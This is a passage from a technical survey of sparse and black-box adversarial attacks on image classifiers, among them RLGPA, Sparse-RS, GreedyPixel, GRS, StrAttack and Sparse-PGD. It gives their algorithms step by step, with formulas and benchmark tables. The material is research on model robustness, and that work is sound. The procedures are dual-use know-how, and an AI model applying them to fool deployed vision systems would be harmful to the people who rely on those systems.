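| Boundary Attack with biases from *Guessing Smart* | 9.00 | 4.89 | 13.86 | 8.83 |
| CAB | 11.20 | 4.73 | 18.69 | 6.19 |

HopSkipJump, which estimates the direction of the boundary between right and wrong labels, hardly improved on PAR's result. The other three attacks reduced the distortion much further. The two that ended with the lowest distortion, CAB and the biased Boundary Attack, both use the current noise to decide where to make changes.

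The researchers designed PAR for transformers, but it removed 84% of the median distortion on both networks in the table. Average distortion fell by 81% on ResNet-101 but only 67% on the transformer, so the transformer results probably include more images on which PAR left a lot of noise.

PAR's main advantage is that it reduces distortion quickly at the start. On a small hybrid network, it removed about as much distortion in 60 queries as the Boundary Attack did in 950. In targeted attacks on another hybrid, it cut the median distortion from 152.3 to 39.8. The Boundary Attack, the best of the five other attacks tested, reached 52.6.

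These distances don't measure how much of the picture has changed. PAR minimises total distortion, which can be lower in a picture with more altered blocks. For example, four blocks with a distortion of 2 each have a combined ℓ2 distortion of 4, which is less than that of a single block with a distortion of 5. The follow-up attack can also spread the changes again, because the ordinary Boundary Attack adds noise everywhere, including in the blocks that PAR has just restored. The difference mask from *Guessing Smart* is zero in those blocks, so an attack that uses it adds no noise there. Shi and colleagues consider PAR hardly comparable with attacks that minimise the number of altered pixels.

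### Smaller groups as fewer changes remain

RLGPA, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, does minimise the number of changes. It restores groups of colour values instead of square blocks, and sets the size of each group as a share of the values that are still altered:

`g = L × 0.002 / k, rounded up to a whole number`

Here L is the number of altered values, and k is 0.5 for coarse groups, 1 for medium ones and 2 for fine ones.

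| Values still altered | Coarse | Medium | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 603 | 302 | 151 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A simplified calculation shows why the groups should shrink. Suppose the wrong label depends on 100 altered values at random positions, and restoring any of them fails. When 150,528 values are still altered, a random group of 302 has about an 82% chance of avoiding all 100. When only 1,000 are still altered, a group of 302 has almost no chance, but a group of 2 has an 81% chance.

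The attack works in short rounds:

1. Choose a group size and an order of testing.
2. Divide all the values that are still altered into groups of that size.
3. Restore up to 32 groups, one per query, and undo each restoration that brings back the right label (or, in a targeted attack, loses the target label).
4. Return to step 1 with the values that remain.

There are three ways to form and order the groups. The first puts values with similar changes together and restores the smallest changes first. The second forms random groups and starts with those that have the largest average change. The third uses a record of earlier tests, with a score for each value:

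`score = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)`

After a successful test, the attack leaves the tested values at their originals and drops them from the search. Every remaining value therefore has zero successes, and its score is 1 / (failures + 2), so the third order starts with the groups whose values have the fewest failed tests. A value that keeps appearing in failed groups is probably one that the wrong label depends on, so it makes sense to test it later.

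None of these rules uses position, so a group can be spread over the whole image. RLGPA's results show how few values an attacker needs to alter, but not how small a connected area would be enough.

A small neural network, the scheduler, chooses among seven combinations of group size and order. Its inputs describe the attack's progress, such as the share of values still altered, the queries left and the outcomes of recent tests. They don't include the picture. The scheduler learns from one picture to the next through reinforcement learning, and is rewarded for restoring more values.

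### How RLGPA compares with SparseEvo

Zhou and colleagues tested 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and 200 ImageNet pictures for each type of attack. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded within each limit on altered values:

| Test | Queries | Values altered, at most | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, targeted | 1,000 | 5% | 90% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, targeted | 2,000 | 5% | 95% | 99% |
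| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, targeted | 2,000 | 1% | 25% | 61% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, targeted | 10,000 | 0.5% | 11.5% | 27.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, targeted | 20,000 | 0.5% | 29.0% | 75.5% |
| ImageNet, transformer, targeted | 20,000 | 0.5% | 15.5% | 73.0% |
| ImageNet, transformer, untargeted | 2,000 | 0.5% | 74.0% | 51.5% |
| ImageNet, transformer, untargeted | 5,000 | 0.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% |

Pointwise had no successes at the 1% limit on CIFAR-10. RLGPA is clearly ahead when the limit is strict and many queries are allowed, but SparseEvo can be much better with fewer queries. On CIFAR-10, this is partly because RLGPA restores so few values at a time. Even if every restoration with coarse groups succeeded, it would need nearly 600 queries to get from 3,072 altered values down to 5% of them, so a limit of 1,000 queries leaves little room for failed restorations.

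Counting altered values rather than altered pixels may also favour RLGPA. It can restore one colour channel of a pixel and leave the other two altered, while SparseEvo, as Vo and colleagues published it, restores whole pixels. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the values is about 30, which could be 10 whole pixels or one value in each of 30 pixels. RLGPA may therefore alter up to three times as many pixels at the same share of values.

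Attacks with access to gradients can still find much smaller perturbations. Zhou and colleagues adapted σ-zero, a white-box attack, to targeted attacks. On ResNet-50, it altered a median of 0.09% of values, compared with 0.34% for RLGPA after 20,000 queries. When at most 0.1% of values could be altered, σ-zero succeeded on 60.5% of pictures and RLGPA on 3.5%. RLGPA's fixed colours and its more limited information about the classifier may each explain part of this gap.

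### What the learned scheduler adds

Zhou and colleagues ran several controlled comparisons on 100 targeted CIFAR-10 attacks with 2,000 queries each:

| Version | Success at the 1% limit | Median values still altered |
|---|---|---|
| Full learned scheduler | 59% | 24.5 |
| Always medium groups, fewest failures first | 57% | 25.5 |
| Learned order, always medium groups | 62% | 25.5 |
| Scheduler without information on the attack's progress | 44% | 44.5 |
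| Scheduler with learning switched off | 21% | 122.5 |
| Groups never rebuilt | 21% | 128.0 |

The scheduler's training carries over to new pictures. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 40 pictures, froze it, and tested it on 20 others. The median number of altered values fell from 165 without training to 23 with it, and results improved on all 20 pictures.

But an attacker doesn't need a learned scheduler to get these results. A fixed rule that always uses medium groups and tests those with the fewest failures first did about as well as the full scheduler, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Letting the scheduler choose the group size didn't help significantly either. The untrained scheduler is a weak baseline because its arbitrary preferences can lock it into a bad choice. Five untrained networks gave very different results, and the best reached a median of 29.

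Rebuilding the groups and recording failures seem to matter more. The failure record is most useful late in the search, when ordering groups by it restored 0.46 values per query. Trying the largest changes first restored 0.10 per query, and trying the smallest first restored 0.04. Early in the search, coarse groups with the smallest changes were the most productive.

The best group size depends on the picture and the goal. On CIFAR-10, groups of 1% of the altered values worked about as well as the usual 0.2%. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the 1% groups stalled with about 2% of the picture's values still altered, while the 0.2% groups reached 0.3%, or about 450 values. The simplified calculation may explain the difference. If the wrong label depends on all 450 values, a random 1% group has about a 1% chance of containing none of them, and a 0.2% group has about a 41% chance. On CIFAR-10,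 where about 25 values remain altered at the end, a 1% group has a 78% chance.

### Segmentation networks

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so even an attacker who sees only labels can start from the original image and use the number of changed labels much like a score. SegPAR, the attack by Song and colleagues, does this bottom-up, adding altered pixels within the area of each predicted class. Despite its name, it is not an extension of Patch-wise Adversarial Removal.

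Song and colleagues also adapted Pointwise and SparseEvo to segmentation by keeping a restoration only if enough pixels still had wrong labels. On street scenes, with at most 1,000 queries, SegPAR lowered one network's mean overlap between predicted and true areas from 0.798 to 0.101 by altering 3.3% of pixels. SparseEvo lowered it to 0.228 by altering 5.4%, and Pointwise lowered it to 0.433 by altering 5.7%.

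## Building up from single pixels

The attacks in the previous section start with too many altered pixels and restore as many as they can. Other attacks start from the original image and alter one or a few pixels at a time. Most of these repeatedly propose a change to some pixels, test it, and keep or discard it. They differ mainly in how they generate proposals and whether they can later restore an altered pixel.

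Testing pixels one by one takes many queries on a large picture. Suppose each pixel may take any of eight extreme colours, with red, green and blue each at zero or full strength. A plain greedy search then needs 8 × 50,176 = 401,408 queries to find the best first pixel of a 224 by 224 picture. It has to repeat nearly all of them for each later pixel, because the gain from changing a pixel depends on which pixels have already been changed. Choosing 50 pixels this way takes about 20 million queries.

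### Early pixel searches

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, first tested whether altering a single pixel could change a classifier's label. They picked pixels at random, set one at a time to a strong value and checked the label. At the strongest setting on CIFAR-10, almost 80% of the pixels they tried changed the label. However, that setting was far outside the valid range for pixel values, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on real pictures.

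Their second attack, a greedy local search, keeps every value within the valid range:

1. Pick 10% of the pixels at random as candidates.
2. Change each candidate strongly on its own, and record the probability of the true label.
3. Take the few candidates that lowered this probability most, and change all of them in the picture, usually by a different amount than in the test.
4. If the label is still right, make the pixels in small squares around the ones just changed the new candidates, and return to step 2.

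The first round takes about 5,000 queries on a 224 by 224 picture. With squares 10 pixels wide, each later round takes at most 100 queries per pixel changed in the previous round. On average, the attack altered about 0.5% of an ImageNet picture.

Searching near earlier successes saves queries, but the attack can miss good pixels far from its random starting points. It also tests pixels one at a time but then changes several together, and it doesn't undo a round that makes things worse. Still, the attack did learn something about the network from its queries, since more than 23% of the pixels it chose were among the top 10% in a gradient map that the researchers computed separately, compared with about 10% for a random choice.

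The One-Pixel attack changes a single pixel, so it avoids the problem of combinations. It uses differential evolution, a search that keeps a collection of candidates, each consisting of a position and a colour. It makes a new candidate from three old ones:

`new = a + F × (b − c)`

With F = 0.5 and positions (10, 12), (20, 8) and (16, 4), the new position is (12, 14). The new candidate replaces an existing one if it does better. The jumps get smaller as the candidates gather around a good pixel.

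CornerSearch, from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, tests each pixel one at a time in all eight extreme colours and ranks the results. It then samples combinations, favouring pixels near the top of the ranking. This avoids rescanning the whole image after adding each pixel, but the initial scan still takes 401,408 queries on a 224 by 224 image. A pixel that helps only in combination with another will rank low, so it is rarely sampled.

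GreedyFool uses gradients instead of the scan, so it is a white-box attack. According to *GreedyPixel*, the first stage adds pixels that have large gradients and lie where changes are hard to see, and the second stage removes the less important ones. This removal corrects for adding too many pixels, but it can't add better ones that the first stage missed.

### Swapping pixels in and out

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, proposed an attack that can replace its early choices. Sparse-RS alters the full number of allowed pixels, k, from the start:

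1. Choose k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Restore some of them, and alter the same number of other pixels, again in random extreme colours.
3. Query the picture. Keep the swap if it lowers the margin, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the label changes or the queries run out.

(For targeted attacks, step 3 uses a loss based on the target label instead of the margin.)

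The earlier four-block picture shows why swapping helps. Blocks A and B each contained a bicycle wheel, and blacking out both was the only two-block change that flipped the label. Probing single blocks led the search to black out C and then A, which left a margin of 0.22. A search that can only add blocks has to stop there. A swap that restores C and blacks out B lowers the margin to −0.11, so the attack succeeds.

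Swapping one block at a time can also get stuck. If block D in that picture had a value of 0.3 instead of 0.1, blacking out C and D would leave a margin of 0.24, and swapping just one of them for another block would raise it. Replacing both at once with A and B would lower the margin to −0.03. This is one reason to swap several pixels at a time early in the search. With 50 pixels and a limit of 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS swaps about eight at first, four after 50 queries, two after 1,000 and one after 4,000. Croce and colleagues also tried keeping the number constant throughout the search. Swapping many pixels each time lowered the success rate, while swapping few kept it high but took more queries.

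They also calculated how long random swapping takes if every value contributes separately to the score, as in a linear model. Suppose a picture has d values, m of them are good enough, and the attack wants all k of its values to come from those m. If it swaps one value at a time and starts with none of the good ones, the expected number of queries is

`k × (d − k) × sum of 1 / ((k − i) × (m − i)) for i = 0 to k − 1`

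For k = 150 and the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 picture, the formula gives:

| Values that are good enough | Share of all values | Expected queries |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.1% | 37 million |
| 5,000 | 3.3% | 26,000 |
| 15,000 | 10% | 8,500 |

Measuring every value separately would take about 150,000 queries. By comparison, random swapping finds good values fairly quickly, but it is very inefficient at finding the very best ones. Real attacks can be much faster than the table suggests, because they may succeed when only some of the pixels they change are useful.

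Croce and colleagues report these results on ImageNet, with limits of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones:

| Goal | Pixels altered | Classifier | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 50 | VGG-16 | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| Untargeted | 50 | ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| Untargeted | 150 | ResNet-50 | 100% | 359 | 49 |
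| Targeted | 150 | ResNet-50 | 95.6% | 14,470 | 6,960 |

The averages count each failed attack as having used the full limit. Fifty pixels are 0.1% of the picture, so an attacker who can see the classifier's scores needs to change very little of it if the pixels can be anywhere and take any colour.

CornerSearch did worse than Sparse-RS despite using far more queries. With about 600,000 queries per picture and 50 altered pixels, it raised ResNet-50's error rate to 72%, compared with 95.8% for Sparse-RS. Both figures include pictures the network misclassified before the attack. In targeted attacks with 150 pixels, CornerSearch succeeded on only 2% of pictures. It was designed to alter as few pixels as possible, mainly in untargeted attacks, so neither test suits it well.

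Sparse-RS also beat PGD0, a white-box attack that takes gradient steps and then cuts the perturbation down to k pixels. ResNet-50's error rate under PGD0 was 81.2%. Croce and colleagues attribute PGD0's weaker result to the limit on the number of pixels, which is hard to optimise gradually because each pixel is either changed or not. Gradients still helped in some tests. When the limit applied to colour values instead of whole pixels, the white-box attack PDPGD produced the target label on 94.2% of pictures for ResNet-50, compared with 80.0% for Sparse-RS.

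### GreedyPixel

GreedyPixel goes back to adding pixels without swapping. It uses the surrogate only for the gradient ranking described earlier, which it works down one pixel at a time. For each pixel, it queries the target with all eight combinations of moving red, green and blue up or down by the full limit ε. It keeps the best combination if this lowers the target's margin, and otherwise leaves the pixel unchanged.

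Each pixel takes eight queries. On CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 4/255, the attack succeeded on all the test pictures and averaged 1,997 queries, enough to test about 250 of a picture's 1,024 pixels. On ResNet-50 with 224 by 224 pictures, success depended heavily on the query limit:

| Query limit | Share of pixels it can test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5% | 60.0% |
| 50,000 | 12.5% | 89.2% |
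| 100,000 | 25% | 98.1% |
| 400,000 | Nearly 100% | 99.9% |

With no limit on the size of each change, 20,000 queries were enough for 99.9% success, and the average fell to 980 queries. A few pixels can fool the network if they change a lot, but many more have to change when each can change by at most 4/255.

The surrogate's ordering helped modestly. With 20,000 queries on ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 60.0% of pictures using the main surrogate, 57.6% and 59.2% using two others, and 54.9% using a random order. Ordering by ResNet-50's own gradients raised the success rate to 86.1%, so a good order can help a lot, but these surrogates provided only a small part of that benefit.

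*GreedyPixel* reports no direct comparison of success rates with Square Attack or the Parsimonious attack. The closest figures come from Oe and colleagues, who measured 84.6% for Square Attack and 72.0% for the Parsimonious attack after 1,000 iterations on a ResNet-50, also with changes of at most 4/255. Even if the network misclassified a quarter of their pictures from the start, Square Attack would have succeeded on about 79% of the rest and the Parsimonious attack on about 63%. GreedyPixel reached 60.0% with a query limit 20 times as high. The networks and pictures may differ, but block-based attacks seem much more efficient when queries are scarce.

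GreedyPixel's changes are hard to see. Viewers in a 30-person study judged 49 of 50 ImageNet pictures altered by GreedyPixel indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 43 for GFCS, which also combines a surrogate with queries, and 38 for AutoAttack, a set of attacks that alter the whole picture. When the attacker could change a pixel by any amount, the number fell to 20 of 50 for GreedyPixel, compared with two for BruSLe, another attack that changes few pixels.

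The study did not include block-based attacks. The paper's only visual comparison with Square Attack is an image-generator example, where Square Attack caused more distortion. GreedyPixel would probably be harder to notice on ordinary photographs too, because it leaves most pixels unchanged while Square Attack changes nearly all of them. But a block-based attack can also leave most of the picture unchanged, as the Saliency Attack did when it changed only 3.4% of values, though its limit on each change was larger.

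### What single-pixel updates can reach

*GreedyPixel* objects that block updates can't produce most pixel-level patterns, which is true when the blocks have a fixed size. A 4 by 4 grey image in which each pixel's value can go up or down has 2^16 = 65,536 possible patterns. If the pixels must change together in 2 by 2 blocks, only 2^4 = 16 of these remain, and the best pattern may well be among those excluded.

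An attack with 20,000 queries can test at most 20,000 patterns, whichever set it draws them from. Trying eight combinations for every 16 by 16 pixel block of a 224 by 224 image takes 1,568 queries, while trying eight for every pixel takes 401,408.

Suppose a block has 256 values in one colour channel, all with equally large gradients, and moving one value in its better direction gains 1. Testing both directions takes two queries, whether the attack moves one value or the whole block. If all the gradients have the same sign, moving the block gains 256. If the signs are random, moving it in the better direction still gains about 13 on average, because the signs rarely cancel exactly. Moving the values separately gains 256 in either case but takes 512 queries. With random signs, the block gains about 13 times as much per query, while separate moves gain about 20 times as much per changed value.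 An attacker with few queries should therefore prefer blocks, and one who wants to change few pixels should prefer single-pixel updates.

The larger set of patterns also doesn't guarantee that a greedy search will find the best one. *GreedyPixel* argues that after a full pass no single-pixel change can lower the loss further, and that repeated passes approach the best possible result. The bicycle picture is a counterexample to the first claim if each block stands for a pixel that the attack may black out. If the attack tests wheel B before wheel A, blacking out B doesn't lower the loss, so the attack leaves B unchanged. Once A is blacked out, blacking out B would lower the loss, but the first pass has already tested B and doesn't return to it.

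A second pass would fix that mistake, but more passes don't help if two pixels have no effect until both change. Single-pixel updates can in principle produce any pattern, but an attack that accepts only improvements can't always get from one pattern to another.

### Proposing with gradients and accepting with the loss

Gradient-guided random search (GRS) combines Sparse-RS's swaps with gradients from the target classifier. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced it as a replacement for sparse-AutoAttack, the standard test of how well classifiers resist changes to a few pixels. Sparse-AutoAttack runs Sparse-RS and two versions of the white-box attack Sparse-PGD, and counts the classifier as fooled on an image if any of the three succeeds.

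Sparse-PGD follows the gradient and accepts every step, even one that makes the attack worse. Sparse-RS accepts only improvements but ignores the gradient. GRS works as follows:

1. Start with k random pixels in random colours, and compute the gradient of the margin.
2. Use the gradient to predict how much each unaltered pixel would help if added, and how much each altered pixel contributes now.
3. Draw some pixels to add, favouring those with a high predicted gain, and the same number to drop, favouring those with a low contribution.
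4. Set every value of the new pixels to 0 or 1, following the sign of the gradient.
5. Run the classifier on the result, and keep the swap only if the margin falls.
6. After a rejected swap, don't propose the same pixels again until a swap succeeds or too few other pixels remain.

(Far from success, the gradient comes from a related loss instead of the margin.)

The draws in step 3 use a setting called the temperature, T:

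`chance of choosing pixel i is proportional to exp(z(i) / T)`

Here z(i) is the pixel's score in standard deviations above the average. A pixel two standard deviations above average is 7.4 times as likely as an average one when T = 1, but only 1.6 times as likely when T = 4. GRS uses T = 4 for additions and T = 1 for removals, because the gradient predicts removals better. On four ImageNet classifiers trained on adversarial examples, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, which would be 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.63 to 0.65 for removals and 0.06 to 0.12 for additions. On two of these networks, adding the pixels with the highest predicted gains raised the margin on average instead of lowering it.

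The table shows the percentage of test pictures that still got the right label after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Each run had 10,000 steps. The Sparse-PGD column gives the better of its two versions:

| Classifier | Pixels altered | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
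| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, XCiT transformer | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

sAT and sTRADES were trained against Sparse-PGD. When that attack changes 20 pixels, sAT still classifies 75% of images correctly. Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, brought this down to 35.2%. The networks had become much better at resisting gradient-based attacks than at resisting 20-pixel changes in general. On both networks, the gains that the gradient predicted from adding a pixel correlated negatively with the actual gains, so following the gradient was worse than ignoring it.

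On XCiT, the gradient was useful and Sparse-RS fell almost ten points behind Sparse-PGD. GRS did well in both situations. It was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack, or within one percentage point of it, on 17 of 18 combinations of classifier and pixel limit, and its advantage was statistically significant on eight. The exception was another CIFAR-10 classifier, where GRS left 6.4% of pictures correctly classified and sparse-AutoAttack left 4.7%.

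Removing parts of the attack shows that the acceptance rule matters most. When GRS accepted every swap, as Sparse-PGD does, it left 87.2% of pictures correctly classified on sTRADES instead of 58.0%. Across the classifiers tested, this change weakened the attack by between 9 and 29 percentage points. In a slightly simpler version of the attack, choosing pixels at random instead of with the gradient weakened it by only 0.5 to 1.3 points on five CIFAR-10 tests, and choosing colours at random weakened it by 0.9 to 2.5. A search with 10,000 steps can recover from many poor proposals if it rejects the harmful ones.

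GreedyPixel did badly in the same comparison, even though it used the target's own gradients to rank pixels. On the ordinary ResNet-50, it left 42.2% of pictures correctly classified when limited to the top 50 pixels in its ranking. Sparse-RS left only 5.3%, although it started with random pixels and had no gradients. The 50-pixel limit puts GreedyPixel at a disadvantage, because it normally continues down its ranking until the label changes. But the gap shows how much an attack can lose if it ranks pixels on the original picture and never replaces one it has chosen.

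Each step of GRS takes three runs of the classifier, counting a gradient computation as two, compared with one for Sparse-RS. Part of GRS's lead over Sparse-RS may therefore come from the extra computation, since both attacks run for the same number of steps in the main results. The comparison with sparse-AutoAttack is more favourable to GRS, because sparse-AutoAttack's full set of attacks takes up to seven runs per step. On CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 pictures, while the full set took an estimated 527 to 699 seconds.

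The result on sTRADES is still partly unexplained. GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points there, and using the gradient to choose pixels and using it to choose colours both contributed to its success. Yet measurements of single additions, removals and colours showed no benefit from the gradient. The gradient may help in combinations of changes, which tests of single pixels don't measure.

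## Grouping pixels that act together

One way to find pixels that act together is to measure which pixels in an existing perturbation strengthen each other's effect. Another is to divide the image into groups of neighbouring pixels in advance and penalise the perturbation for each group it changes, so that the changes are concentrated in a few regions.

### Sharing credit among pixels

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. To apply it to an attack, imagine making the changes one at a time in a random order and recording how much each one helps when its turn comes. A change's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

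`φ(i) = average over all orders of F(changes up to and including i) − F(changes before i)`

F measures the attack's progress, such as the drop in the margin. In the earlier four-block picture, blacking out wheel A alone lowers the margin by 0.06, blacking out wheel B alone does nothing, and blacking out both lowers it by 0.54. A contributes 0.06 in the half of the orders where it comes before B and 0.54 in the other half, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. B contributes 0 when it comes before A and 0.48 when it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.24. Blocks C and D keep their separate effects of 0.15 and 0.04.

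The top two blocks are now A and B, the pair that flips the label. But an attacker who may black out only one block would choose the wrong one by Shapley value, because A has the highest value even though C has a larger effect on its own.

The interaction between two changes is their joint effect minus their separate effects:

`I(A, B) = F(A and B) − F(A) − F(B)`

For the two wheels, the interaction is 0.54 − 0.06 − 0 = 0.48. A positive interaction means that the changes reinforce each other, as in the two-pixel counterexample to submodularity, where the interaction is 0.87. A negative interaction means that the changes interfere with each other or are redundant.

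### Components of a finished perturbation

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, used Shapley values in two ways. They first asked which regions make an attack cheaper. They divided each picture into an 8 by 8 grid, ran attacks that could change only some of the 64 regions, and recorded how large a perturbation each attack needed. A region is important if opening it to the attack reduces that size by a lot on average. (An attack with no open regions is impossible, so they added a narrow border around the picture for it to use.)

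The important regions were similar for two attacks whose perturbations looked very different. One attack kept the total distortion small, while the other limited the largest change and spread its changes over the whole picture. On a photo of a girl, the second attack changed all parts of the picture about equally, but the important regions were mostly on her face. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, the two attacks' importance maps had overlap scores of 0.68 to 0.76, compared with 0.47 to 0.67 for maps of the changes themselves. Each score comes from only ten pictures, and even two unrelated maps with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 would score about 0.5.

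The second use was to split a finished perturbation into components whose pixels interact strongly:

1. Treat each block of 4 by 4 pixels as one unit, to save computation.
2. Estimate each unit's Shapley value, where F is the target label's logit minus the true label's logit.
3. Combine neighbouring units into candidate groups of four, and estimate the interaction within each group.
4. Merge the groups with the strongest interactions, whether positive or negative.
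5. Treat the merged groups as the new units and repeat, until each component contains 64 of the original blocks.

For a group S, Wang and colleagues define the interaction as

`I(S) = φ(S treated as one unit) − sum of φ(i) over all i in S`

They describe the second term as what the members contribute independently. However, their formula for φ(i) averages over all orders, including those in which the other members are already present, so each member's value includes a share of the joint effect. For the two wheels, the formula gives 0.54 − (0.30 + 0.24) = 0, although the wheels are a clear example of interaction. As printed, the formula captures only combinations that link at least two members of the group to something outside it. If the experiments followed the printed formula, the components are not simply the sets of pixels that most strengthen each other's effect.

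The components did not match visible parts of the picture. In one portrait, a single component covered the neck, some hair and other areas with no obvious meaning. The method also restricts the components' shapes, because it merges only neighbours and makes every component the same size.

Most components were mainly on the object, with a share of 56% to 69% for ordinary networks and 79% to 90% for networks trained on adversarial examples. The researchers had cropped the pictures to the object, so even randomly placed components might often have landed on it, but the cropping can't explain the difference between the two kinds of network. Adversarially trained networks also had more components that mainly lowered the true label's score instead of raising the target's. On photos of birds, for example, these made up 83% of components for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 58% for the ordinary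 version.

Computing the exact Shapley value of one of n units takes on the order of 2^n runs of the network. Wang and colleagues reduce this to n × K × T runs for all the units together by splitting each change into K small steps, estimating each step's effect from gradients, and sampling T random sets of each size. A 224 by 224 picture has 3,136 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, so if K and T were both 10, the first round would still take 313,600 runs.

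All this work starts from a perturbation found by another attack. Splitting the perturbation into components shows how its parts work together, but it is not a region search and doesn't produce a smaller perturbation.

### StrAttack and the sum of group distortions

StrAttack, by contrast, groups pixels while it computes the perturbation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, designed it as a white-box attack. It slides a square mask over the picture, and the pixels under the mask at each position form a group. If the picture is W pixels wide, the mask r pixels wide and the step between positions, called the stride, is S pixels, each row has

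`(W − r) / S + 1`

positions. An 8 by 8 picture with a 4 by 4 mask has 2 × 2 = 4 separate groups at stride 4, and 3 × 3 = 9 overlapping groups at stride 2. In the diagram, each number stands for 2 by 2 pixels and gives the number of groups that contain them:

```
stride 4      stride 2
1 1 1 1       1 2 2 1
1 1 1 1       2 4 4 2
1 1 1 1       2 4 4 2
1 1 1 1       1 2 2 1
```

(Groups could also follow the colours in the picture, but StrAttack uses squares.)

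The attack then looks for the perturbation d that minimises

`loss(x + d) + γ × (total distortion)² + τ × sum of N(G) over all groups G`

The loss is zero once the target label has the highest score. N(G) is the distortion within a group, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared changes. The weights γ and τ set how much each penalty counts. There is also a limit on the largest change.

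The last term, known as the group lasso, concentrates the changes in fewer groups. One group with a distortion of 4 has the same total distortion as four groups with 2 each, but the sum of group distortions is 4 in the first case and 8 in the second. Within a group, the term depends only on N(G), so it does not favor changing one pixel over changing many.

The perturbation must meet several requirements at once, so Xu and colleagues use ADMM, a method that gives each requirement its own copy of the perturbation. One copy shrinks to reduce the total distortion, another clips its values to the allowed range, and a third reduces the number of altered groups. The method updates a main copy using the loss gradient while keeping it close to the others, and it tracks the differences between them to bring them together over time. If groups overlap, each group needs its own copy, which takes much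 more memory.

The copy that handles the groups uses the rule

`new d in G = d in G × max(0, 1 − t / N(G))`

where t depends on τ. With t = 2, a group with a distortion of 5 shrinks to 3, and a group with a distortion of 1.5 drops to zero. Once the pattern has settled, the attack sets the smallest remaining changes to zero, fixes the support, and adjusts only the values inside it.

Both attacks in the following table succeeded on every picture with randomly chosen target labels. The groups were 2 by 2 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 13 by 13 on ImageNet:

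| Pictures | Attack | Values changed | Total distortion | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 2,956 (96%) | 0.35 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10 | StrAttack | 487 (16%) | 0.35 | 0.050 |
| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner | 263,140 (98%) | 0.68 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet | StrAttack | 52,328 (20%) | 1.06 | 0.075 |

Xu and colleagues say that StrAttack finds sparse regions without changing individual pixels more strongly. The CIFAR-10 results partly support this, since total distortion hardly differed. On ImageNet, however, total distortion was 56% higher and the largest change was 2.5 times as big. Overlapping groups made the CIFAR-10 perturbations slightly less sparse, with 562 values changed.

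An attacker can't get the same result by trimming an ordinary perturbation. Only 6.7% of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations still worked after being cut down to as many values as StrAttack changed.

### Counting groups instead

The sum of group distortions charges more for a group the more it changes, which discourages the attack from making full use of the groups it has. A penalty on the number of changed groups, called the group L0, avoids this. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, minimise

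`loss(x + d) + λ × number of groups with any change`

while limiting every change to 0.05. After each gradient step, the attack keeps a group as it is if N(G)² exceeds a threshold proportional to λ, and otherwise sets it to zero. (The full rule also allows for clipping.) With a threshold of 4, a group with a distortion of 5 stays at 5 instead of shrinking to 3, and one with 1.5 again drops to zero.

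The attack begins with λ near the value at which no group is worth changing. It then lowers λ in stages, starting each stage from the previous perturbation, until the label changes. The "homotopy" in the title refers to this gradual change of the problem. The search is bottom-up because more groups become worth changing as λ falls. The number of changes can still jump after a small drop in λ, so the attack also limits how many it may add in each round.

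In targeted attacks, the grouped version succeeded on every picture and changed an average of 5.5 out of 80 groups on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 out of 423 on ImageNet. These groups contained 502 and 7,711 colour values, about three times as many as the same researchers' ungrouped version changed (165 and 2,706). An attacker who wants compact regions therefore has to alter a larger area.

### A fixed number of groups

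With a penalty, the attacker finds out how many groups the attack uses only at the end. The structured version of *Sparse-PGD* sets the number in advance:

`maximise loss(x + p * m), using at most k groups`

Here p holds the proposed changes and m is the mask. The attacker chooses a pattern, such as a 3 by 3 square or a whole row, and the attack keeps a score for every position where the pattern fits. It works as follows:

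1. Select the k positions with the highest scores, and stamp the pattern onto the mask at each one. Pixels covered twice still count as 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, and move the proposed changes in the direction of its sign.
3. Add up the mask's gradient over the pixels under the pattern at each position, and use the sum to update that position's score.
4. If the selection stays the same for three steps and the attack still fails, replace the scores with random ones.

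Sparse-PGD left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifying 1.9% of pictures correctly when it altered two 3 by 3 patches. LOAP, another white-box patch attack, left 4.5%, and a version of Sparse-RS adapted to patches left 6.7%. With one altered row, Sparse-PGD left 1.0% and Sparse-RS left 22.5%.

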